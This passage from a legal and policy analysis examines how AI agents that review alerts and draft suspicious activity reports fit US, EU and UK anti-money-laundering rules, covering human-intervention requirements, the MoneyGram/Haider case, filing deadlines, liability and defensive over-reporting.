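FinCEN notes that existing rules and guidance generally prohibit sharing SARs with personnel outside the United States, except in limited circumstances, such as with a bank's foreign head office. If a vendor runs its model in Ohio but a support engineer in Dublin can open a draft SAR, the bank may be breaking those rules. It's less clear whether the bank would be breaking them if the server were in Dublin but nobody there could read the data. A bank should ask both where the vendor stores the data and where the people with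 access to it work.

Masking names, as Naik and colleagues' system does, reduces the risk but may not remove it. Someone at the vendor who also had the bank's transaction data could recognise a student who received money from 41 senders and sent four wires to one account. Running the model on the bank's own hardware, as OCBC does, avoids this risk.

### The case for looser rules and the critics' case

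Supporters of looser rules argue that banks spend too much time proving they followed a procedure. FinCEN quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's criticism of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in AML supervision. Many commenters on FinCEN's 2024 proposal, now withdrawn, made similar complaints. Commenters feared a "check-the-box" exercise for banks that already assess their risks, and worried that examiners might penalise a bank for moving resources from low-risk to high-risk customers. Some respondents to a 2021 request for comments objected that supervisors might expect banks to apply model risk guidance to their AML controls.

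Checks can also delay a useful tool. Suppose 500 of a bank's alerts should be escalated each year, and its staff catch 80% of them. If a new agent would catch 90%, the bank misses 25 more cases during a six-month validation than it would have with the agent. The vendor may also release another version before the validation ends.

But if the agent would catch only 70%, a bank that skips the validation misses 25 more cases every six months, and it can't know the agent's catch rate without a test. A blind rerun of old alerts could give a rough answer in much less than six months. The disagreement is therefore more about whether banks will test enough when nobody requires it than about whether they should test.

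Critics think the agencies have given banks too little help. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that bankers must now resolve many concerns about agentic AI themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, a concern that extends beyond SARs but also applies to them.

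Merrill's long delay in acting on its samples shows why early criticism can be valuable. Under FinCEN's proposal, an examiner who saw such samples at a bank could still raise them informally, and a bank that ignored the comment would risk formal action. But if the bank's program was properly established, formal action could not begin until the failure was significant or systemic.

To judge that, the examiner has to know how many alerts the agent wrongly closed and whether those errors had a common cause. Both are much harder to determine if the bank keeps no record of closed alerts. Regulators could address this by requiring logs only for alerts that software closes. This would add little staff work, so banks would keep most of the time that the October 2025 guidance saves.

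## European Union rules on human intervention

The European Union will soon require banks to keep a record of closed alerts, whether a person or an agent closed them. Article 77 of its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) covers each assessment of possibly suspicious activity, "whether or not such assessment results in a suspicious transaction report". The bank must record the information it considered and the result, and keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends. Article 77 doesn't mention alerts, but a level-one review seems to count as an assessment. If the student's bank were in Dublin and its agent closed her alert, a note reading "Payments consistent with a group trip" would probably not be enough.

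The Regulation applies from July 10, 2027. It will bind banks directly, whereas the current rules are directives that the 27 member states have implemented in different ways, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026). It also lists the few automated decisions that require human intervention.

### The decisions on the list

Under Article 76(5), a bank may let automated processes or AI systems make decisions on three conditions:

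- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who its customers are and what they do with their accounts.
- Certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report.

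The human intervention condition covers decisions to start, refuse or maintain a customer relationship, and to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer. It also covers decisions to increase or reduce due diligence on a customer. It does not mention decisions to close an alert or report a suspicion.

| What the agent does in the student's case | Does the Regulation require a person? | What it leaves open |
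|---|---|---|
| Closes the alert | No | Whether anyone must check a sample |
| Escalates the alert | No, unless this also changes the due diligence on her | Whether a higher risk score is such a change |
| Drafts a report | Yes, the compliance officer must send it | Whether the officer must read it |
| Recommends ending the relationship | Yes, for the decision itself | How much the person must do |

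The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines in June 2026 that accept automatic closing of alerts in some cases, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. AMLA evidently doesn't read the Regulation as treating every closed alert as a decision to maintain the relationship, though one could argue that closing the student's alert is such a decision, because the bank keeps the student as a customer. Under that reading, a person would have to intervene in nearly every closed alert.

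Escalating the alert sends the case to an investigator anyway. But if the software also moves the student into a high-risk category, the bank must apply enhanced due diligence to her, and that increase in scrutiny needs human intervention. The simplest solution is for the investigator to confirm the new category before it takes effect.

Holding a payment isn't on Article 76's list either. Article 71 generally forbids a bank from carrying out a transaction it suspects involves criminal money until it has filed a report and followed any instructions from the authorities. If an agent stopped the student's fourth wire, Article 76 wouldn't require a person to check the decision, because the student is an existing customer.

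The condition on data could restrict agents more than the one on human intervention. Monitoring a customer's transactions is part of due diligence, so an agent may use the 41 transfers. But the Regulation deals with information from other banks in a separate chapter, so on a literal reading, an agent that makes decisions couldn't use the replies from the senders' banks about the missing concert tickets, although an investigator could. Article 75 also allows the bank to share AI-generated information with other members of an information-sharing partnership only if the process had "adequate human oversight".

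### Who sends the report

Article 69 requires a bank to report promptly when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money comes from crime, whatever the amount. Reports go to the national financial intelligence unit, the EU counterpart of FinCEN.

Banks must assess transactions against any relevant facts "known to them or which they are in possession of". This wording covers facts that only an agent has seen more clearly than the American "reason to suspect" does. If the agent found the three other students and stored the result in a file that nobody opened, the bank still possessed the information.

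The compliance officer must send the report. Software can't hold this post, because the Regulation requires banks to protect the officer from retaliation and to tell the supervisor if they remove the officer. Article 11 makes the officer responsible for reporting, but neither it nor Article 69 expressly requires the officer to read each report. An officer who let an agent submit reports automatically in the officer's name might meet the requirement to "transmit" them, but it would be hard to say the officer had taken responsibility for them. The Danish prototype built by Axelsen and colleagues marks reports "ready for submission", but an officer would still need to submit them.

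Under Article 18, a bank can't outsource reporting suspicious activity, except within a corporate group in the same country. It also generally can't outsource decisions on a customer's risk profile or approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious activity. A managed service like Bretton's could therefore prepare a report for an EU bank but not send it.

It's less clear whether a bank is outsourcing when its own staff run a vendor's agent. If it is, an automatic update that made the agent more likely to accept innocent explanations could be a problem, because the vendor would have changed the detection criteria without the bank's approval. AMLA must issue guidelines on outsourcing by July 2027.

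### Ending the relationship

An agent may recommend closing the student's account, but Article 76 requires meaningful human intervention in the decision. It makes no exception for cases where the law leaves the bank little choice. Under Article 21, for example, a bank must end a relationship if it can't complete its due diligence, perhaps because the student won't explain the transfers.

The student could then ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. But Article 73 forbids the bank to tell her that it has reported her or assessed her transactions for a possible report. The bank might explain the closure by pointing to questions she didn't answer. The Regulation is unclear on whether the exception for reports removes only her right to an explanation of the report, or also of a resulting closure. Either way, the exception doesn't affect the duty to involve a person.

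A bank can also suspend an account without closing it. AMLA's draft allows temporary suspensions while the bank waits for missing information. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) points out that the draft sets no time limit. If an agent blocked the student's payments for three months, it would affect her almost as much as losing the account, but blocking payments isn't clearly on Article 76's list.

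### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to banks and fills some of these gaps. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baker McKenzie says such effects include a prolonged impact or exclusion, so losing a bank account would probably count, and a long suspension might too.

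The right has exceptions. Baker McKenzie explains that an organisation relying on one must, in certain cases, still give people at least the right to obtain human intervention. Those cases are decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has consented to. When EU or national law authorises the decision instead, that law must set suitable safeguards. A recital in the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation states that banks should be able to use automated decision-making under Article 22, and Article 76 of that regulation sets the conditions. Organisations must also tell people that they make such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

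Under the GDPR, a person with a right to human intervention can ask for it after the software has decided. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation makes intervention a condition of every decision it lists, whether or not the customer asks for it. This probably means that a person must act before the decision takes effect, because customers already have a separate right to challenge decisions and the condition would otherwise add little. However, the regulation's wording, "subject to", doesn't strictly rule out a later review.

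Much depends on the meaning of "solely". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to close the student's account could itself be an automated decision if the investigator nearly always follows it.

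Many systems fall between the two categories. *When is a Decision Automated*, an article on migration and asylum systems, argues that legal definitions don't capture tools that assist a human decision-maker rather than replace one. Bank agents that gather evidence and recommend an outcome are tools of this kind. The investigator makes the final decision, but the agent has chosen most of what the investigator reads.

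The European rules on human intervention mainly protect customers from wrongful suspicion, and the GDPR does nothing about wrongly closed alerts. Suppose an agent wrongly closes an alert about a student whose account received payments for concert tickets. She has no reason to object, because the closure benefits her. The people who paid for the tickets are harmed, but Article 22 gives them no right to have a person review her case.

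### What counts as meaningful

The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation doesn't define "meaningful". The usual standard comes from guidelines on the GDPR that the EU's national data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. These require the review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's result without having any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

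For the student's account, the reviewer would need access to her transactions and her answers, not just the agent's summary. They would also need the power to keep the account open without first persuading a manager. Under Article 76, the review is also meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, so the reviewer should check both that the 41 transfers are real and that closing the account is a reasonable response to them. A criminal may have tricked her into forwarding the money, in which case a warning and a limit on transfers might be better.

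A reviewer who approves 100 closures in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each and would struggle to meet this standard. A high approval rate alone is weaker evidence of poor review, because reviewers who accept all 500 of an agent's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the agent may have been right. Planting wrong recommendations in the queue would help distinguish these cases.

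The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has also issued guidance on human oversight of automated decisions. Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* suggests that other regulators and companies may also use it. None of this guidance sets a minimum review time or an acceptable error rate, so banks have to choose their own.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

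The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and one entry covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Looking for money laundering isn't a credit assessment, so that entry doesn't cover it, whether or not the fraud exception applies.

Another entry covers law enforcement, but only systems used by or for public authorities. The Act's recitals also exclude financial intelligence units' administrative analysis of anti-money-laundering information from the law-enforcement category. It would be odd for a bank's report-writing software to be high-risk when the software a unit uses to analyse the report isn't.

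Agents that review alerts and draft reports are therefore probably not high-risk. That could change if a bank reused their output for other decisions. For example, if a system deciding on the student's loan application used the agent's finding that she resembles a money mule, that system would be assessing her creditworthiness.

The Act separately bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. An agent that helps an investigator trace the 41 transfers is much less likely to fall under the ban than a model that rates the student as a likely criminal from her age and nationality.

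For systems that do fall under Annex III, the high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The original date was August 2, 2026. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The new date is almost five months after the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation starts to apply.

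Organisations that use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, whether or not the system was labelled high-risk. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, which still applies regardless of the label, to taking measures that support such understanding.

### AMLA's guidance on monitoring

On June 3, AMLA (2026) opened a consultation on draft guidelines for monitoring customers. Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* that AMLA published the final version on December 2. The provisions below are from the June draft, and AMLA may have changed them since.

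According to CMS, the draft permits automatic closing only if the automated analysis shows no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material signs of risk. On a strict reading, a person would have to close the student's alert, because 41 unrelated senders are a sign of risk even if she has a good explanation. On a looser reading, the agent's own conclusion counts as the automated analysis, so the agent may close any alert it classifies as harmless. The condition would then offer little protection, because an agent that wrongly accepted the group trip as the explanation could still close the alert.

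The draft allows AI tools with "effective human oversight, where needed" (quoted in Frigo, 2026, *AMLA ongoing monitoring guidelines*). Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, objects that the draft never requires human intervention to be meaningful. Article 76 already requires this for the decisions it lists, and AMLA's guidelines can't remove that requirement, so the objection matters most for alerts. Privacy First also argues that people can't properly judge a machine's view of whether someone is a criminal, and wants AMLA to treat automated crime detection in this field as prohibited. If that argument is right, a stronger rule on human intervention wouldn't help, but the evidence on reviewers is more mixed.

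Banks would also have to understand the tools they buy. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026) explains that a firm shouldn't adopt a vendor's default settings without validating them, or use a tool for important monitoring decisions without understanding well enough how it works. The draft doesn't require full technical interpretability. The Electronic Money Association wants AMLA to confirm that firms don't need a vendor's source code, model parameters or training data, as long as they can explain and challenge what the tool does. This may be the only workable standard for an agent built on a language model, because a bank couldn't work out from the parameters why the agent closed a particular alert. The bank would learn more by rerunning the case with one fact changed.

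The association also asks AMLA to make clear that firms needn't adopt AI, since rules or manual checks may work well enough for a small firm. According to CMS's summary, firms would have to consider whether advanced tools would help them detect crime, but owning such tools doesn't prove that a firm's monitoring works.

Older guidelines from the European Banking Authority, including those on compliance officers and on access to financial services, stay in force until AMLA replaces them, according to AMLA's *Regulatory instruments*. None of the guidelines listed there is specifically about AI.

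AMLA's draft is stricter about software updates than the American rules are. A firm that materially changes its monitoring logic or methods would have to follow a documented process for validating the change. If a vendor's update made such a change, the Dublin bank would have to test the new version and keep the results. The draft doesn't define "materially", as the Electronic Money Association complains, so a bank and its supervisor could disagree about whether a small change to a prompt needs a test.

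## Who is answerable when a report is wrong or missing

When a US bank fails to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), regulators usually penalise the bank, but the Bank Secrecy Act also lets them penalise people who work there. They did so at MoneyGram, a money transfer company. One department there had collected evidence of crime, but the staff who filed SARs mostly never saw it. A bank could easily have the same problem if its agent records evidence in a log that nobody reads.

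### The case against Thomas Haider

MoneyGram's customers send money between outlets, typically convenience stores and internet cafés. Thomas Haider was the company's chief compliance officer from 2003 until May 2008. He oversaw the anti-money-laundering (AML) department and the Fraud Department, which collected customers' complaints. According to FinCEN, many fraud victims were elderly people whom fraudsters had told to pay taxes or fees before collecting a lottery prize.

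In April 2007 the Fraud Department recommended terminating some Canadian outlets and gave Haider spreadsheets on 49 of them. These 49 accounted for about 58% of the fraud reported on transfers to Canada over six months. James Ugoh ran four of them, which had drawn 150 complaints about losses of more than $300,000. He later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes and admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud.

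Haider had the authority to terminate the 49 outlets, but he left the vast majority in place after the Sales Department objected. He also had a draft policy for disciplining high-fraud outlets, but MoneyGram didn't adopt it while he worked there. He set up the AML program so that the complaint totals for each outlet generally didn't reach the analysts who filed SARs. MoneyGram filed no SARs on many outlets with a disproportionate number of complaints. Haider accepted responsibility for these facts in a settlement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*.

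The government had also alleged in a lawsuit that Haider learned in 2004 that Toronto police considered one outlet "dirty" (summarised in the same office's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Sues Thomas E. Haider*). By the time he left, MoneyGram had received hundreds of reports linking that outlet to fraud.

MoneyGram settled first, admitting in 2012 that it had willfully failed to run an effective AML program and agreeing to forfeit $100 million. It also admitted the same gap in information, in that the staff responsible for SARs had no access to the Fraud Department's database, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Federal and State Regulators Target Compliance Officers* (2015).

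In December 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally. The government sued to collect it and to bar him from working for financial institutions. Because of a time limit, FinCEN counted only his last 190 days in the job. At $25,000 a day, it could have fined him $4.75 million for the program failures alone. It also alleged more than 40 SAR violations, with penalties of up to $25,000 each.

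Haider asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act requires "each financial institution" to establish an AML program, so only an institution can break that rule. Judge David Doty disagreed in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Haider* in January 2016. The Act's penalty provision covers any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who willfully violates its rules, with a few listed exceptions that don't include the program rule.

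The ruling let the case continue but did not find Haider liable. At that stage the judge had to treat the government's allegations as true. He also left open whether the proposed ban came too late.

The two sides settled in May 2017. FinCEN announced that Haider had agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years. Because there was no trial, the court never decided whether he had acted willfully. A district judge's reading of the Act also doesn't bind other courts. FinCEN has since penalised other individuals, including Gyanendra Kumar Asre, who received a $100,000 penalty and a five-year ban.

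### From spreadsheets to an agent's log

Suppose an agent checks each alert for other customers who pay the same account and stores the matches in its log, but the bank's case system shows investigators only the agent's conclusion. Like MoneyGram's complaint totals, the link between the student and the three others is then on record but doesn't reach the people who need it.

A BSA officer who knows about this arrangement and leaves it in place is doing something close to what Haider admitted. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* points out that the gap at MoneyGram also prevented AML staff from targeting audits at the worst outlets. A bank's auditors would have the same problem if they couldn't search the log.

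Haider's colleagues, however, handed him the evidence and told him what they thought he should do, whereas a BSA officer may have no idea that one entry among millions connects four students. The penalty provision requires a willful violation, and although FinCEN treats recklessness and willful blindness as willful in civil cases, overlooking one entry is neither. The officer would be at much greater risk of a penalty if they did nothing after seeing months of samples in which the agent had wrongly closed alerts.

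It also matters whether the officer had the authority to fix the problem. Haider could have terminated the outlets himself. A BSA officer who asks for access to the log, but whose managers refuse to pay for it, has a much better defence, especially if the request is in writing.

### Whether an unread finding gives the bank reason to suspect

Haider's case was about what one person knew and did. The bank's own duty to report doesn't depend on any one person, and it applies even if the bank only has "reason to suspect" a transaction. Suppose the agent finds the three other students on March 2, records the match and still closes the alert as a group trip, and nobody reads the log.

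The wording supports the view that the bank had reason to suspect, because the agent had already put the relevant facts together. Otherwise, a bank could reduce its duties by leaving almost all the reading to software.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report these withdrawals but did so only after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank, although the customer and two head tellers accused of helping were acquitted. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, explains that a company can commit a willful violation through its employees' collective knowledge or through flagrant indifference to its duties.

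Some scholars would extend this kind of reasoning to software. Chopra and White (2005) gave a pragmatic account of when an organisation can be said to know what its software knows, in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent was never simply a report on someone's inner state. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their argument, courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Brady discusses in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, has proposed treating some corporate algorithms as employees when deciding liability.

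Existing legal doctrines were built around people. Traditional agency law was designed for human parties and organisations led by humans, according to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026). *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) notes that a corporation's culpability has often depended on what its human agents knew and intended. Petrin (2026) thinks that corporate liability can mostly adapt to AI, but that rules requiring knowledge or intent are harder to apply. Even with human employees, not all courts accept collective knowledge, which means combining what different employees knew to prove that a company acted knowingly. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to do this in a 2010 fraud case against the contractor SAIC.

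If storing the facts were enough to give a bank reason to suspect, the duty would also be impossible to meet. A bank's database contains nearly every suspicious transaction its customers have made, so the bank would have reason to suspect every money mule from the first transfer.

That objection is strong when the bank holds only raw records, but weaker when it also holds an agent's finding. Before March 2 the four students' wires were separate rows in a table, but after the agent ran its search, the bank had a sentence connecting them. The case for "reason to suspect" is stronger still if the agent also wrote "likely money mule" and a bank setting hid that note from investigators.

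This seems to be an open question. Bank of New England concerned reports that a bank must file on large cash withdrawals whether or not it suspects anything, and the knowledge that counted was that of employees. Even if a court found that the bank had reason to suspect the student, it would still have to decide whether the failure to report was willful.

The bank may also have to disclose the log when it does file. According to the FFIEC, supporting documentation includes every record that helped the bank decide it had to file, and FinCEN can request it without a subpoena. If an investigator relied on the agent's log to report the student, FinCEN could probably obtain the log and see that the agent had found the three other students, even if the narrative never mentions them.

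### When the 30 days start

FinCEN wrote its more detailed guidance on timing, *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock* (October 2008), for human reviewers. It gives examples of the rule that the 30-day filing period starts when an appropriate review finds the activity suspicious, not when software flags it.

In one of the guidance's examples, a customer deposits $9,900 on each of two business days, just under the threshold for a cash report. A teller alerts an analyst, who concludes that the deposits are probably an attempt to avoid the report and refers the case to an investigator. The 30-day period for filing a suspicious activity report starts with the analyst's conclusion, even though the investigator hasn't looked at the case yet.

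In another example, software flags large wires by an import and export business. The BSA officer looks at them first but can't tell whether they are suspicious. After ten days of research, an investigator concludes that they are. The period starts only then, because it depends on the conclusion and not on the reviewer's rank.

An agent could fit either part of this guidance. It is software, like the system that raises the flag, but it may do the analyst's job. In the student's case, the difference could make a report 18 days late:

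| Event | Date | Report due if the period starts here | Does it start the period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software raises the alert | March 2 | April 1 | No |
| Agent records "suspicious, likely money mule" | March 2 | April 1 | Unclear |
| Analyst reads the note and refers the case without deciding | March 12 | April 11 | No |
| Investigator determines that the activity is suspicious | March 20 | April 19 | Yes, unless the agent's note already did |

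A bank would argue that the agent's note is just a more detailed flag. Scoring models have labelled accounts high-risk for years without starting the filing period. The bank could add that agents make many mistakes, so a review is not "appropriate" until a person has checked the agent's work.

A regulator could answer that the agent looked up the transactions, compared them with the customer's profile and reached a conclusion, just as the analyst did. This answer is more convincing if the bank lets the agent close alerts by itself. The bank would then be in the awkward position of treating the agent's "not suspicious" as a final determination and its "suspicious" as only a flag.

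The most recent guidance, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), restates the 30-day rule without discussing agents. A cautious bank could count the 30 days from the agent's note, or have a person read every such note within a day or two, so that the dates of the note and the human review are nearly the same. Telling the agent to avoid the word "suspicious" would be a poor solution, since an examiner could go by the agent's findings instead of its wording.

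A late start to the filing period doesn't excuse a long delay either. In ABA Banking Journal's *Uh-Oh—Suspicious Activity Went On for a Year* (2017), compliance specialists answered a BSA officer who learned only when someone sued the bank that its trust department had known about suspicious activity for over a year. The specialists applied the same rule on timing but said the department's silence pointed to a problem with the bank's whole compliance system. They advised the officer to file and to explain the delay in the report.

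A bank that discovers an old finding in its agent's log could follow the same advice. It might not have missed the 30-day deadline, but it would have to explain why nobody reviewed the finding within a reasonable time.

### Legal protection for those who report

A wrong report can also do harm. If the agent writes that the student has a fraud conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, she may want to sue the bank.

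A federal provision known as the safe harbor makes it very difficult to sue a bank over a report. It says that a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents "shall not be liable to any person" for reporting a possible violation of law to the authorities, or for failing to tell the customer about the report. According to FFIEC's manual, the protection also covers supporting documents and voluntary reports below the dollar thresholds. The government can still enforce the law and penalize a bank for a late or inadequate report.

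The provision doesn't explicitly require a report to be accurate. Courts have disagreed about whether the bank must act in good faith. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit found no such requirement. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit protected only banks with a good-faith suspicion that someone may have broken the law.

The circuits' disagreement probably wouldn't matter for most errors by an agent. The BSA officer honestly suspected the student because of 41 real transfers, and the false conviction was an error in an otherwise sound report. If the agent had invented the transfers too, and the officer had approved the draft without opening the file, the Second Circuit's approach would probably still protect the bank. In the Eleventh Circuit, the student could argue that nobody at the bank had a good-faith suspicion, because nobody had considered the facts.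 The bank might reply that it acted in good faith by trusting a tool it had tested.

She would also struggle to prove any of this, because the bank must refuse to produce a SAR even under a private subpoena. On a natural reading, though, the safe harbor covers only the report, so if the bank closed her account because of the false conviction, it would have to defend that decision on other grounds.

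The FFIEC manual says examiners generally should not criticise a bank's interpretation of the facts in a narrative, but it also warns that inaccurate information can make a report difficult or impossible to analyse. Calling the student's transfers "consistent with a money mule" is an interpretation, whereas writing that she received 14 transfers when she received 41 is an error.

### The UK's nominated officer

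British law puts more of the decision on one person. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, staff report their suspicions to the bank's nominated officer. The officer must consider each internal report in light of any relevant information available to the bank and decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion. If it does, the officer reports to the National Crime Agency.

Under section 331 of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a nominated officer who receives an internal report and fails to pass on the information as soon as practicable can commit a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This can apply even if the officer suspected nothing, as long as there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, although a reasonable excuse is a defence. The American provision used against Haider is civil and requires a willful violation, so an honest but careless officer faces greater legal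 risk in the UK than in the US.

Zyphe, a compliance vendor, recommends that in both countries agents draft reports and people attest to them. In the UK, the person attesting must consider the case themselves. If an analyst reports the student internally, the nominated officer can use the agent's summary but can't just adopt its recommendation. The information "available" to the bank presumably includes the agent's log, so an officer who ignored the three other students could be answerable even if the summary left them out.

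But section 331 depends on an internal report, which the Act describes as coming from a person. It isn't clear that an automatic message from an agent would count. If the agent closes the student's alert and no employee raises a concern, the nominated officer has nothing to consider. Employees have their own duty to report, but they are unlikely to report a case they never see.

### Dividing responsibility

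In the US, the people and companies around an agent have very different exposure:

| Who | Main source of liability | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its own duty to report and run an AML program | Many similar failures, or warnings it ignored |
| BSA officer | Personal penalties for willful violations | Knowing about a fault and having the power to fix it |
| Reviewer who signs off | The same penalty provision | Approving a draft despite knowing it is false |
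| Board | The same provision, and claims by shareholders | Ignoring evidence that the program is failing |
| Vendor | Its contract with the bank | Breaking a promise about testing, updates or logs |
| Model developer | Usually its contract with the vendor | Breaking a promise about the model |

The bank is answerable first because it has the duty to report. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a FinCEN action against a broker-dealer whose alleged failures led to at least 160 unfiled SARs. That action, like the MoneyGram and Merrill cases, was about missing reports, not a false narrative written by an AI agent.

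A reviewer who overlooks an invented transfer has made a mistake, not committed a willful violation. A bank can be guilty even when a jury clears individual employees, as happened when Bank of New England was convicted and its tellers were acquitted. Convicting the bank but not the reviewer seems sensible when managers set a pace of 36 seconds per case.

Banks must notify their directors of the SARs they file, but a summary table is enough. That table doesn't cover the alerts an agent closed, so the board may know little about them. If filings fall by a fifth after the bank installs an agent, directors should ask for the results of sampling closed alerts before treating the drop as an improvement. Petrin notes that harm from AI can lead to claims against directors and officers, including derivative claims, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

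The vendor's position under the Act is less clear. It lets the Treasury require suspicious activity reports from a bank's "agent" in the legal sense, but the penalty provision that Judge Doty applied lists partners, directors, officers and employees, but not agents. A vendor that runs investigations for a bank might therefore have a duty to report without being exposed to that penalty.

The developer of the underlying model is even harder to hold responsible. A bank that buys FIS's agent has a contract with FIS, but may not have one with Anthropic, the model's developer. To blame the model for a missed report, the bank would also have to show that the model caused the failure, rather than a rule, a missing data connection or the bank's own settings.

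Contracts can shift the cost of an error but not the duty to report, as the Jenner & Block lawyers pointed out in Law360. Astris Law, an Australian firm, adds that a vendor's terms don't bind the buyer's customers or regulators, and usually put the risk of the agent's output on the buyer. Blaming the software is unlikely to work either. Astris Law cites a tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

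Suppose a bank pays a vendor $400,000 a year, and the contract limits damages to one year's fees. A faulty update makes the agent close hundreds of alerts it should have escalated, and the bank spends $3 million reviewing past cases. Even if the vendor admits fault, the bank bears $2.6 million, plus any penalty. The bank could negotiate a higher limit for errors caused by updates.

The vendor contract's terms on logs and updates may matter more to the BSA officer than its limit on damages. If FinCEN asks what the officer knew about a faulty update, the officer will need the vendor's notices and the dates they arrived.

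## What cheaper reports do to police and to customers

Regulators fine banks for failing to file reports, but hardly ever for filing needless ones. Jim Richards, who used to run AML compliance at Wells Fargo, says in Butler's *More SARs, not better ones* (2026), "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much." Banks therefore have good reason to file when in doubt, a practice known as defensive reporting. The work of writing a report has limited this practice, and drafting agents remove much of that work. If banks start to report customers they barely suspect, police will have more reports to sort through, and more innocent people will end up in a database they can't see.

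### The crying-wolf model

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this problem mathematically. The title refers to the boy in the fable whose false alarms taught people to ignore him. In the model, a bank and the police deal with a single transaction:

1. The bank looks into the transaction, at a cost *m*, and finds either strong or weak signs of laundering.
2. It decides whether to file a report, at a cost *c*.
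3. The police see only whether the bank filed, not how suspicious it was. They uncover the truth about an unreported transaction with probability I₀, and about a reported one with a higher probability.
4. If they find laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine, F. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

The bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent. If α is the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ is the chance that the signs point the right way, the probability of laundering when the signs are weak is

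β₀ = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

The bank will leave such a transaction unreported only if a report costs at least as much as the fine it can expect:

c ≥ β₀ × I₀ × F

Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, 10% of them involve laundering, and the signs are right 90% of the time. The bank finds strong signs in 180 cases, 90 of which are laundering, and weak signs in 820, ten of which are laundering. So β₀, the chance that a weak case is laundering, is 10/820, or 1.2%. If the police uncover 1% of unreported laundering and the fine is $500,000, the expected fine for not reporting a case is about $61 if the signs are weak and $2,500 if they are strong.

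At $100 a report, the bank files only on the strong cases. If a drafting agent cuts the cost to $20, filing on everything becomes the cheaper choice:

| | Reports cost $100 | Reports cost $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share that involve laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Cases the police investigate fully | 82 | 82 |
| Laundering they find | 37 | 8 |
| Innocent customers reported | 90 | 900 |

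The police do the same amount of work in both columns, but in the second they choose cases at random, because a bank that reports every alert gives them no more information than one that reports none. A real bank would probably report far fewer of its alerts, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Why a lower fine may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to reduce the fine. But if the fine is too low, the bank won't bother to look into transactions at all. Takáts shows that a fine can avoid both problems only if

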